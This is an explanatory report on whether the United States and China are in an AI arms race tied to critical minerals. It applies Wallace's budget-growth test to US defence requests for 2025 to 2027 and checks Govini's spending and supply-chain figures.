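# AI arms races and competition for natural resources: how to judge whether states are being driven into one

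## The claim and the background it needs

In an arms race, rival states build up military power faster than usual in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, officials, journalists and researchers have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China in mind. Military AI is AI that armed forces build or buy. It includes software that sorts drone footage, planning tools for headquarters staff, and weapons that pick their own targets.

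States that compete over AI also compete for raw materials. AI models run on chips in data centres, which need metals and a great deal of electricity. The US–Chinese rivalry used to centre on research, talent and data. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes it as shifting towards infrastructure, energy and critical minerals. Critical minerals are those that a government lists as important to its economy or security and at risk of interrupted supply. Many people now warn that the pursuit of AI is pushing states into an arms race, and that minerals and energy are part of what they will fight over.

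### Five links

People who give this warning seldom spell it out. In full it is a chain:

1. AI brings military and economic power.
2. AI depends on energy and on materials that are scarce or come from very few suppliers.
3. States therefore compete for those materials and that energy.
4. Each state reads the other's efforts as a threat.
5. The build-up feeds itself and raises the danger of disaster.

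The usual argument that AI is a source of power is an analogy with industrialisation. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recounts that between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by 7 percent in Russia, which lagged. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. The analogy makes it plausible that a state which misses AI altogether will fall behind, but a race is about leads of a year or two. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, argues that such leads are worth little because knowledge spreads to rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in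 stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades, because those rest on factories and know-how that rivals cannot easily copy. The first link therefore needs evidence that AI makes armed forces or economies markedly stronger and that a lead lasts long enough to use. It is easier to check what governments believe. Military spending is the natural place to start, because a government convinced that AI decides wars will spend money on it.

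Rare earth elements, 17 metals prized for their strong magnetism, are fairly abundant in the earth's crust, as Bradshaw and Munro point out in *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* (2025). The supply risk comes from refining rather than scarcity, because refining is expensive and polluting, and Chinese firms dominate it. This makes refining a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can cut others off. To link AI to competition for a mineral, an analyst has to identify the mineral, the component that needs it, the suppliers and the possible substitutes, and then show that AI uses enough of it to matter. Carayannis and colleagues warn that data on AI's mineral needs are limited.

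Dependence need not lead to competition, since states can buy what they lack. But no international authority can guarantee supplies in wartime, so, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a state that is not self-sufficient has a motive to control resources abroad even if it is otherwise satisfied with the status quo. Jervis counted this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. It is hard to show that AI is what motivates a state to compete for resources, because governments also want the same minerals for cars, missiles and jobs at home. When China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, it was responding to President Trump's tariffs, as Bradshaw and Munro recount, not to an American AI programme.

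Reciprocity means that each side builds up because it sees the other's efforts as a threat, not only because of its own plans. Talk of threats is common, but it is weak evidence of reciprocity because officials and analysts who want money for a programme have always benefited from pointing to a rival. For example, *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI" and that China would never let any country dominate the technology. Dated moves and countermoves are better evidence. If one government restricts chips and the other then restricts a metal, the timing helps to show who was responding to whom.

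The last link in the chain consists of two claims that need separate proof. The first is that responses grow from round to round instead of dying away, and mathematical models of rivalry can show when that happens. The second is that this growth makes a catastrophe more likely, whether a war over mines, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, or an accident with poorly tested software. The historical record on arms races and war is relevant to this second claim. Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race, but he thinks the perception of one could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. If he is right, some of the disasters at the end of the chain could happen without the middle links.

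### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants to attack. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so the other responds in kind.

Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Russia could build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one, and Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He treated the same kind of railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian, and an officer in St Petersburg could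 have written the same memorandum with the names swapped. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

How severe the dilemma is depends largely on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated has time to wait and see, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. It therefore matters a great deal how officials picture coming second in AI, because those who expect ruin will not wait. Vice President Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, has raised the fear that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China).

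Arming can still be rational. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. But Scharre reports that Glaser also thinks a rival's loss of security is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's reaction, and a state is sometimes better off arming even though it knows the rival will follow. Arbel and Tokson argue, by contrast, that talk of a race creates the dilemma, because each country's accelerated investment signals aggressive intent to the other, whose response then looks like proof of such intent. That is plausible, though they cite no Chinese programme that began because of an American speech.

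### Arms race, commercial race, modernisation

Much of what people call an AI arms race is companies competing for customers. According to *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank CEPA, profit drives the leading AI firms, which do not build weapons, and revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. OpenAI would still try to beat Google if China had no AI industry. The companies also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy.

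Ordinary modernisation, such as replacing paper maps with tablets, is not an arms race. Armed forces update their equipment all the time, often with a particular enemy in mind. Scharre reserves the term "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry. Military AI did not meet that standard in 2021.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the rival stopped competing. Spending would fall in an arms race, but a company would keep spending as long as its customers paid, and an army would still need to replace ageing equipment.

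Commercial and military AI races are hard to separate because the same model can write advertising copy and help to plan an air strike. In January, the Department of War (2026), called the Department of Defense until 2025, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the armed forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. A commercial race can thus add to military power while most of its cost stays out of the defence budget.

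### From ore to weapon

The physical path starts with miners digging up ore, from which refineries separate and purify the useful elements: silicon and gallium for semiconductors, germanium for fibre-optic cable, neodymium for the magnets in cooling fans and hard disks, and cobalt for batteries. Factories print circuits onto thin discs of pure silicon and cut them into chips. Data-centre operators install those chips by the thousand, power them around the clock and link them with optical fibre, in which the rare earth erbium amplifies the signal. This provides compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. An armed force then buys access to a finished model for its analysts and planners, or fits a smaller one into a drone or a missile. Missile makers also use rare earths directly. Demand for minerals recurs because the chips need replacing. Participants in the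 workshop that Carayannis and colleagues summarise estimated that data centres often have to replace their graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, every two to three years.

Separate organisations run the stages of this path. Mineral processors, most of them Chinese, come near the start. Nvidia designs the leading AI processors, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, train the models. The US and Chinese governments regulate all of these organisations, mainly through export controls, which are rules that ban the export of a good or require a government licence for it. The armed forces are the final customers. Defence analytics firms, such as Govini in the United States, compile contract, budget and supplier data and sell analysis of it to armed forces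 and contractors.

Formal models of arms races treat all the American organisations as "the United States" and all the Chinese ones as "China", which leaves out disagreements within each country. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes one such disagreement. In mid-July 2026, the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month they learned that they could disregard the order for now. The order stemmed from a feud between Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over limits that the company had tried to place on military use. Meanwhile, officials at the National Security Agency argued that they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

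### How the claim took hold

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became the Third Offset strategy. In Pentagon usage, an "offset" is a technological edge that makes up for an enemy's strengths. Battlefield nuclear weapons offset larger Soviet forces in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons did so from the 1970s. *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches 'Offset Strategy'* (Breaking Defense, 2014) gives his priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. AI was not among them, although some later accounts trace the AI race to his speech.

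Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put it at the centre a year later. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, set out five building blocks:

- learning machines that spot warning signs or react faster than people can
- software that helps commanders to decide
- wearable electronics and similar aids for soldiers
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- networked, partly autonomous weapons that can withstand jamming and cyberattack

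Robert Work justified the programme partly by pointing to rivals' efforts. He said China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and Russia's chief of general staff had spoken of fully robotic units. He expected the 2017 budget to include perhaps $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. He also warned against counting on a lasting advantage, since commercial firms were driving AI and everybody would be able to get it. By May 2016, he was describing the whole strategy as a hypothesis about what AI and autonomy would make possible, in remarks reprinted in DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

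China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are already treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and security. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, pensions and city management, but defence comes up throughout, and two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military users is a basic principle. The council also admitted that China lagged in high-end chips and foundational materials, so China was worried about physical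 inputs from the beginning.

Work and the State Council both pointed to what other countries were doing, as one would expect from the security dilemma. Both also had their own reasons. Work wanted to restore a fading lead in conventional weapons, and the council wanted a new source of growth for an ageing country.

Talk of an AI arms race spread faster than the AI programmes themselves. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. The Department of Defense announced its AI strategy the following year, a day after a White House order on AI (*DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019). By the end of 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang had told a debate audience that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", and Foreign Policy (2019) had published a rebuttal.

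In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that put it close to the leading American AI companies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026). That summer the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 uses the phrase "AI arms race" and tells the armed forces that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Scharre has kept to his view. In an interview with Rodriguez, he called the contest an "adoption competition" that the armed force best able to absorb the technology will win.

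The two governments have also begun to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. After the second meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This principle concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit how much AI either side builds.

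## Deciding whether military AI spending amounts to an arms race

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for arms races that relies on budgets instead of speeches. Scharre relays it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace reserved the term for rivalries that meet four conditions:

1. The rivals have "roughly comparable" capabilities.
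2. Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
3. Their military outlays grow abnormally fast at the same time.
4. The rivalry causes that growth, and unrelated domestic forces do not.

The first two conditions rule out a great power arming against a much weaker one. The third separates racing from ordinary modernisation. The fourth excludes states that happen to arm at the same time for their own reasons, such as creating shipyard jobs.

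Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 to 25 percent. A budget that grows by 4.5 percent a year doubles in about 16 years. At 10 percent it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 25 percent in about three.

Other researchers use different criteria. Paul Diehl, in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), required each rival's spending to grow by at least 8 percent a year over three years. Colin Gray, in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971), set no numerical threshold and asked whether adversaries were arming rapidly and with attention to each other's behaviour.

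Part of the disagreement is about how to combine two countries' figures. Wallace multiplied the two growth rates and counted a product above 90 as a race. Two states that each raise military spending by 10 percent score 100, but so does a pair in which one raises it by 50 percent and the other by 2, which looks like one state arming alone. Diehl's rule excludes such a pair. It also requires the growth to last, which excludes a single large budget and is one reason he could use a lower threshold. Any fixed threshold fits some states better than others, because a government whose economy grows by 8 percent a year can raise military spending by 8 percent without devoting a larger share of the economy to it.

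### Scharre's argument

Scharre granted in 2021 that the United States and China arguably meet the first two conditions. He rested his case on the third:

1. An arms race requires abnormally fast growth in military spending.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so nobody can count AI systems the way analysts count ships. Spending on it is hard to calculate too, but crude estimates exist.
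3. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for 2020. That was about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.
4. Private companies invest far more, but mostly not in weapons, so including their money would weaken the case for an *arms* race.
5. Military AI spending is therefore much too small for the term.

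Scharre has since put AI's share of the US defence budget at about 1 percent.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth. A category that makes up 0.7 percent of a budget could still be doubling every year. The estimate also covers only research and development, so it leaves out whatever the armed forces spent on buying and running AI systems. But the small share shows that AI was not driving total spending. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 4.5 percent to 10 percent takes an extra $38.5 billion in one year, nearly eight times the AI spending that Bloomberg Government found.

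The test is also worth applying to AI spending alone. This narrower version tests whether both sides' spending on military AI is growing abnormally fast, however small it is. People who describe the Anglo-German naval race similarly count battleships, usually, and largely ignore what either country spent on cavalry. The narrower version departs from Wallace's definition, which concerns total outlays, but it is closer to what most people mean by an AI arms race.

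### The American budget, 2025 to 2027

The American fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. Defence money now comes in two main parts. Congress approves the regular ("discretionary") part every year. The Department of War also wants one-off ("mandatory") money, which it hopes Congress will pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. The figures below are from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), except the 2026 figure for autonomy, which officials gave in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*.

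| $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular money | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 |
| One-off and supplemental money | 13.6 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
| Total defence | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | – | 13.4 (requested) | 54.0 |
| AI and joint command and control | – | – | 58.5 |

The total grew by 17.1 percent in 2026 (1,009.1 ÷ 861.9 = 1.171) and would grow by 43.7 percent in 2027 (1,450.0 ÷ 1,009.1 = 1.437). Both rates exceed Wallace's 10 percent, and the second is far above the top of his range.

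The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which links sensors and weapons across the services. That is 4.0 percent of the request, nearly six times the share that Scharre reported for 2020. Most of it, $46.0 billion, would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, with commercial capacity for surges in demand. The plan, set out in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), also includes regional computing centres and containerised computers for use in the field. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office systems. The Maven Smart System, a command platform that uses AI, and a related network would together receive $2.3 billion, and $2.2 billion would go to research.

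Spending on autonomous and remotely operated systems would quadruple from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion, or 3.7 percent of the total. If no programme is counted under both headings, AI and autonomy together would come to $112.5 billion, or 7.8 percent.

Much of the drone money would pass through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that works with US commandos to test drones and similar systems. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), that appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

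The one-off request includes $102.5 billion for AI, drones and defences against drones, nearly all of it new. This equals 10.2 percent of the 2026 budget, so it would push total growth past Wallace's threshold even if all other spending stayed flat. Scharre's argument held for 2020 but would not hold for 2027 if Congress granted the request.

### Traps in the figures

Congress has shown little sign of granting the request in full. Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators had made another reconciliation bill for defence less likely. By early September, the regular bills moving through Congress included $1.0 billion for the autonomous warfare group and nothing for the AI Arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

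In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-off requests into the regular budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the group, which would bring its budget to about $4 billion. That is roughly 18 times its 2026 budget but 7 percent of what the department wanted. The senators object mainly to the method of funding. They argue in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress in drones, munitions and other areas needs steady annual increases and that one-off funding cannot deliver it.

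If Congress passes the regular $1,100 billion but no one-off money, total defence spending will grow by 9.0 percent in 2027 instead of 43.7 percent. Removing the $46.0 billion for the Arsenal leaves $12.5 billion for AI, or 1.1 percent of the budget. That remainder may still include $2.9 billion of smaller one-off AI items, and without them the share would be 0.9 percent. Both shares are close to Scharre's 1 percent, so almost all of the apparent jump in AI's share comes from the Arsenal, which Congress has not funded.

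Money that Congress has enacted may also remain unspent, and Wallace's definition concerns outlays. Regular defence money rose by only 1.1 percent in 2026, and the rest of that year's increase came from the reconciliation law of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that almost a year after the law passed, the government had obligated (committed to contracts and other uses) only 50 percent of its money. Counting only half of that one-off money cuts the growth for 2026 from 17.1 to about 8.3 percent, which looks like a fairly ordinary year rather than a race. This correction is rough, because regular money takes time to spend too.

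The one-off requests are also meant to fund several years of spending. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $53.6 billion drone programme as a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over five years, it would come to $10.7 billion a year. Counting the full amount in 2027 would make spending appear to jump that year and then drop sharply in 2028.

Wallace's thresholds are in real terms, but budget documents mostly give nominal figures. With inflation at 3 percent, nominal growth of 9.0 percent is real growth of 5.8 percent. For AI, adjusting by ordinary inflation figures can understate a buildup, because the cost of getting a given task done by AI has been falling quickly. An armed force with a flat AI budget may still be building up fast.

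Relabelling existing programmes can make spending appear to grow. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the autonomous warfare group essentially absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. The 2026 budget was the first to give autonomy its own section, but the armed forces had been buying drones for decades. For *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, Sherman (2025) searched the budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated" and found the $13.4 billion spread across hundreds of existing lines. One of the few like-for-like comparisons is the Navy's request for autonomy, which rose by $2.2 billion, or 71 percent, to $5.3 billion, including three MQ-25 uncrewed refuelling aircraft.

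Much of what appears under "autonomy" has little to do with AI. The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion drone programme as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion to defend against other people's drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and container platforms
- $4.5 billion for the software and testing that let machines work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, training and upkeep

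The item closest to AI is therefore 8 percent of the programme. The 2026 request had a similar balance, with $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft and $1.2 billion for software and other enabling technology. The total includes drones that soldiers steer by remote control as well as drones that navigate on their own.

There is also no consistent series for AI itself. When a reporter asked for the AI totals for 2025 and 2026, a Department of Defense official gave the figure for autonomy instead. The department listed $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 request, far less than the $5 billion that Bloomberg Government found for 2020. AI spending is very unlikely to have fallen by almost two-thirds in five years; the two organisations were counting different things. The $58.5 billion for 2027 uses a third definition, which includes command and control, so any growth rate calculated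 across these figures is meaningless.

Sources can report different costs for the same programme. The department's overview puts the AI Arsenal at $46.0 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts it at $29.5 billion, probably because it counts only procurement and research, not operations. A Defence Blog article gives only the $4.2 billion in the procurement account. The department also uses the same figure, $20.6 billion, for all defences against drones in one document and for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" in another, so adding up headline figures is likely to count some spending twice.

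Secrecy tends to make estimates of military AI spending too low. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and the only public description is that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The Congressional Research Service excludes classified programmes from its figures.

Including private investment overstates military AI spending. A data centre that a company builds to serve office workers is not military spending just because the armed forces also use it. The defence budget already includes the armed forces' payments for commercial models, so an analyst who adds the companies' own investment counts part of the same activity twice. That investment belongs in a separate column, as evidence of what the armed forces could draw on.

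### China and Europe

An arms race requires at least two states, and China's military AI spending is much harder to measure because its government publishes a total for defence but none for military AI. It announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which adds items that the official budget omits, estimated China's military spending at $314 billion in 2024, up 7.0 percent from 2023 after inflation. That growth is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below both his threshold and Diehl's. China's economy was growing by about 5 percent a year, so most of the increase did not require a larger share of national income.

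In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), one of the few detailed estimates of Chinese military AI spending, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy used Chinese procurement records for 2020 to arrive at a figure of more than $1.6 billion a year. SIPRI put China's total military spending that year at $252 billion, so AI's share was about 0.6 percent, close to the American share of 0.7 percent. The estimate is best read as a minimum, since secret contracts do not appear in public records. It also covers only one year, so it cannot show how fast spending is growing. No published figure shows whether China's military AI spending has since grown by 10 percent a year or by 100 percent.

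Military spending in Europe, including Russia, is growing in the way Wallace had in mind. SIPRI found that it rose by 17 percent in 2024 to $693 billion. Germany's spending rose by 28 percent and Russia's by 38 percent. The increases may well continue, because the Department of War wants allies to spend 5 percent of national income on defence. But the main cause is the war in Ukraine, and much of the money goes on ammunition, air defence, vehicles and soldiers. Europe and Russia could meet Wallace's test with no AI at all, so an analyst who finds abnormally fast growth in total spending still has to show that AI has something to do with it.

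### The dispute over the word "race"

Some people would call the competition a race even if AI stayed at 1 percent of the budget. They can argue that a small share of spending may have large effects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Someone applying Scharre's test in 1944 would not have identified that spending as unusual.

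They can also argue that because AI has both civilian and military uses, private spending adds to military power without showing up in the defence budget. Hegseth's order to adopt new commercial models quickly is one example. This is a good reason to distrust the budget as a measure of military strength, but it is weaker evidence of an arms race, because companies spend most of that money competing for customers.

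An arms race could also be about speed. Scharre himself points out that biologists use the term for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other, each getting faster just to keep up. Armed forces could do the same by handing more and more decisions to machines, because the side that waits for a human will react too late. Scharre considers this idea useful, although it does not fit the traditional definition in security studies. Such a race needs no abnormal spending, so budgets cannot confirm or refute it. The relevant evidence would be how long armed forces take to put a new model into service, which tests they skip, and which decisions they stop reserving for people.

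Finally, officials say that they are racing. The department's 2027 budget overview introduces the AI Arsenal with "To win the AI arms race". Stated intentions deserve some weight, especially when spending follows, but the overview is meant to persuade Congress to provide the money. Will Roper, who warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China", was then in charge of buying equipment for the Air Force. Both the department and Roper would have had a reason to claim there was a race even if there wasn't one, though this doesn't show that the claim is false.

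Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote that the "arms race" label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". The term suggests a contest over one kind of weapon, in which more is better and one country is ahead. But AI is used in thousands of products, from maintenance scheduling software to missile guidance systems, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. The label also encourages haste, so Scharre advises governments to avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race.

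The two camps are partly answering different questions. The history of arms races can help predict what will happen between Washington and Beijing only if the current case resembles the old ones, and spending growth is a large part of that resemblance. Concern about armed forces rushing out untested software does not depend on the history, and "rushing" describes the problem better than "arms race" does.

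### The verdict on each condition

The United States and China are comparable enough to be in an arms race. The United States spent about three times as much on its military as China did in 2024, according to SIPRI, which is a large gap for states described as "roughly comparable". But the gap in AI is much narrower, as DeepSeek showed by quickly releasing a rival to OpenAI's o1.

American and Chinese military policies are interdependent in general, but less clearly so in AI. Deterring China is one of four main aims in the American budget, which includes $11.7 billion for forces and bases in the Indo-Pacific. But the case for the AI spending is more domestic than the slogan about an arms race suggests. The Department of War mentions no Chinese programme in either its fuller explanation of the $46.0 billion or its justification for the drones. In the first, it complains that its offices have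 been buying graphics processors piecemeal and paying too much, and in the second, it cites lessons from recent conflicts.

American military spending growth is borderline. If Congress provides the full request, growth will average 29.7 percent a year before inflation across 2026 and 2027, which is abnormal by any standard. With regular funding alone, it will average 13.0 percent, or 9.7 percent after inflation of 3 percent. That is just below Wallace's threshold and above Diehl's, though Diehl's test requires a third year. Even the full request would take about 4.4 percent of national income, an estimate scaled up from the 3.22 percent that the Senate Appropriations Committee gives for its own bill. The committee notes that its figure is substantially below the Cold War average.

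The growth is not simultaneous, as far as anyone can tell from public figures. China's total has been rising by about 7 percent a year, with no sign of a jump to match the American one. The narrower test, which looks at AI spending alone, can't be applied to either country, because China publishes no figures and American officials keep changing the definition. Govini and other defence analytics firms sell longer series that could supply the missing American figures if their categories stay the same from year to year.

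Nobody has shown that rivalry in AI is driving the growth in spending. The Department of War wants $47.0 billion in one-time funding for munitions, and the Senate committee says American military operations in 2026 showed how low stocks were. Another $36.0 billion would go mainly to barracks and other facilities. The $48.7 billion request for critical minerals is slightly larger than the one for the AI Arsenal and covers more than 50 materials for every kind of weapon. Rivalry with China probably explains part of the minerals request, but AI is only one of many uses for these materials.

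By Wallace's definition, the United States and China were not in an AI arms race as of late 2026. A single vote in Congress could change that assessment for the United States. For China, it would change only if total spending grew by more than 10 percent a year, or if there were credible evidence of a surge in military AI that the official budget does not show.

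## Checking the figures published by defence analytics firms

The Department of War has no consistent series for AI and China publishes none, so journalists and officials often take their numbers from defence analytics firms. Two reports by one such firm, Govini, founded in 2011, have been especially useful to them. The 2017 report supplied spending figures for some of the early talk of an AI arms race, and the 2025 report counted how many American weapons contain minerals that China restricts. Readers can check most of what is in both reports with simple arithmetic.

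### How contracts become totals

A firm like Govini starts with public government records of contracts, grants and "other transaction" awards, which are looser agreements that agencies often use for prototypes. Each record gives an amount, a recipient and a short description. Officials don't label contracts as "AI", so the firm has to decide which ones count. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), Govini does this with supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples people have labelled and then sorts the rest. The firm calls its set of categories a taxonomy. It adds up the amounts in each category to get a total for each year.

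Analysts use most of their judgement in deciding how to categorise spending. Suppose the Army pays $10 million for a tank simulator in which the enemy vehicles follow a script. One analyst would file it under AI and another under training, without either making an arithmetical mistake. The records also cover only what agencies buy from others, so they omit the salaries of government scientists who write software themselves.

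Tracing suppliers is harder than adding up contracts. The company that signs with the Pentagon is the prime contractor. Its direct suppliers are tier 1, their suppliers are tier 2, and so on down to the refinery and the mine. The government knows its prime contractors well but knows little about the lower tiers. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the main federal contract database. The database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96 percent, by value, of the goods the Pentagon bought from 2020 to 2024, but that entry gives the origin of the finished product, not of its components. All but one of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter list the United States, yet Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, found Chinese magnets in it.

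Analytics firms fill in the lower tiers of supply chains by inference. Christine Michienzi (2025), in *Finding Adversaries Hiding in the Defense Department's Supply Chains*, describes software that scans news articles, social media posts and financial filings to find links between companies and weapons. For example, if an article reports that the Air Force has chosen General Atomics and Anduril to build an uncrewed combat aircraft, the software links both companies to the programme. It may also wrongly link Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman because the article mentions that they lost. Even a correct link can go out of date when a supplier leaves.

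The more links a supply chain map traces, the less likely it is to be entirely right. If each link is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all six links in a chain will be right only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). In 2024 the Air Force assessed three commercial tools and found their supply chain maps 60 to 70 percent accurate. The tools flagged risks that did not exist and missed some real suppliers. GAO, which reports this test, does not name the tools, so it would be unfair to attribute the result to Govini.

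### The 2017 report on AI, big data and cloud

Govini's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy*, published in late 2017, put the Pentagon's spending on AI, big data and cloud computing at $5.6 billion in fiscal year 2012 and $7.4 billion in fiscal year 2017. Robert Work, who had championed the Third Offset strategy as deputy secretary, wrote the foreword. He said the figures would show whether the department was "putting its money where its mouth is", so he was judging his own programme. Christian Davenport (2017), in *Future wars may depend as much on algorithms as on ammunition*, reported the same figures in the Washington Post and wrote that the Pentagon was acting "amid a technological arms race with China".

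A rise from $5.6 billion to $7.4 billion is 32 percent, which sounds like a lot. Spread over five years it is a compound annual growth rate of 5.7 percent, the constant yearly rate that would take the first figure to the last:

(7.4 ÷ 5.6)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.057

That growth is before inflation, and it is close to the 4 to 5 percent after inflation that Wallace considered normal for military spending, so judging by the headline figures alone, there was no arms race.

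Spending on AI grew much faster than the total. It made up 33 percent of spending in 2017, or $2.44 billion, and had grown by 14.5 percent a year since 2012. That rate implies AI spending of about $1.24 billion in 2012 (2.44 ÷ 1.145⁵). AI therefore accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $1.8 billion increase, or two thirds. Cloud computing accounted for most of the rest, and spending on big data, by far the largest category in 2012, hardly grew.

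So the case for a race depends on the AI category, and Govini filed some surprising things under it:

| Item counted as AI | Spending in FY2017 ($ million) | Growth per year since FY2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 557.5 | 14.3% |
| Computer vision | 492.3 | 19.0% |
| Modelling and simulation | 298.2 | 13.7% |
| Supercomputing | 258.4 | 9.7% |
| Deep learning | 238.1 | 14.9% |
| Machine learning | 195.5 | 14.3% |
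| Virtual agents | 98.3 | 16.9% |
| Neuromorphic engineering (brain-like chips) | 97.8 | 13.7% |
| Natural language processing | 82.9 | 16.8% |
| Quantum computing | 68.8 | 16.8% |
| Data mining | 48.0 | 4.4% |

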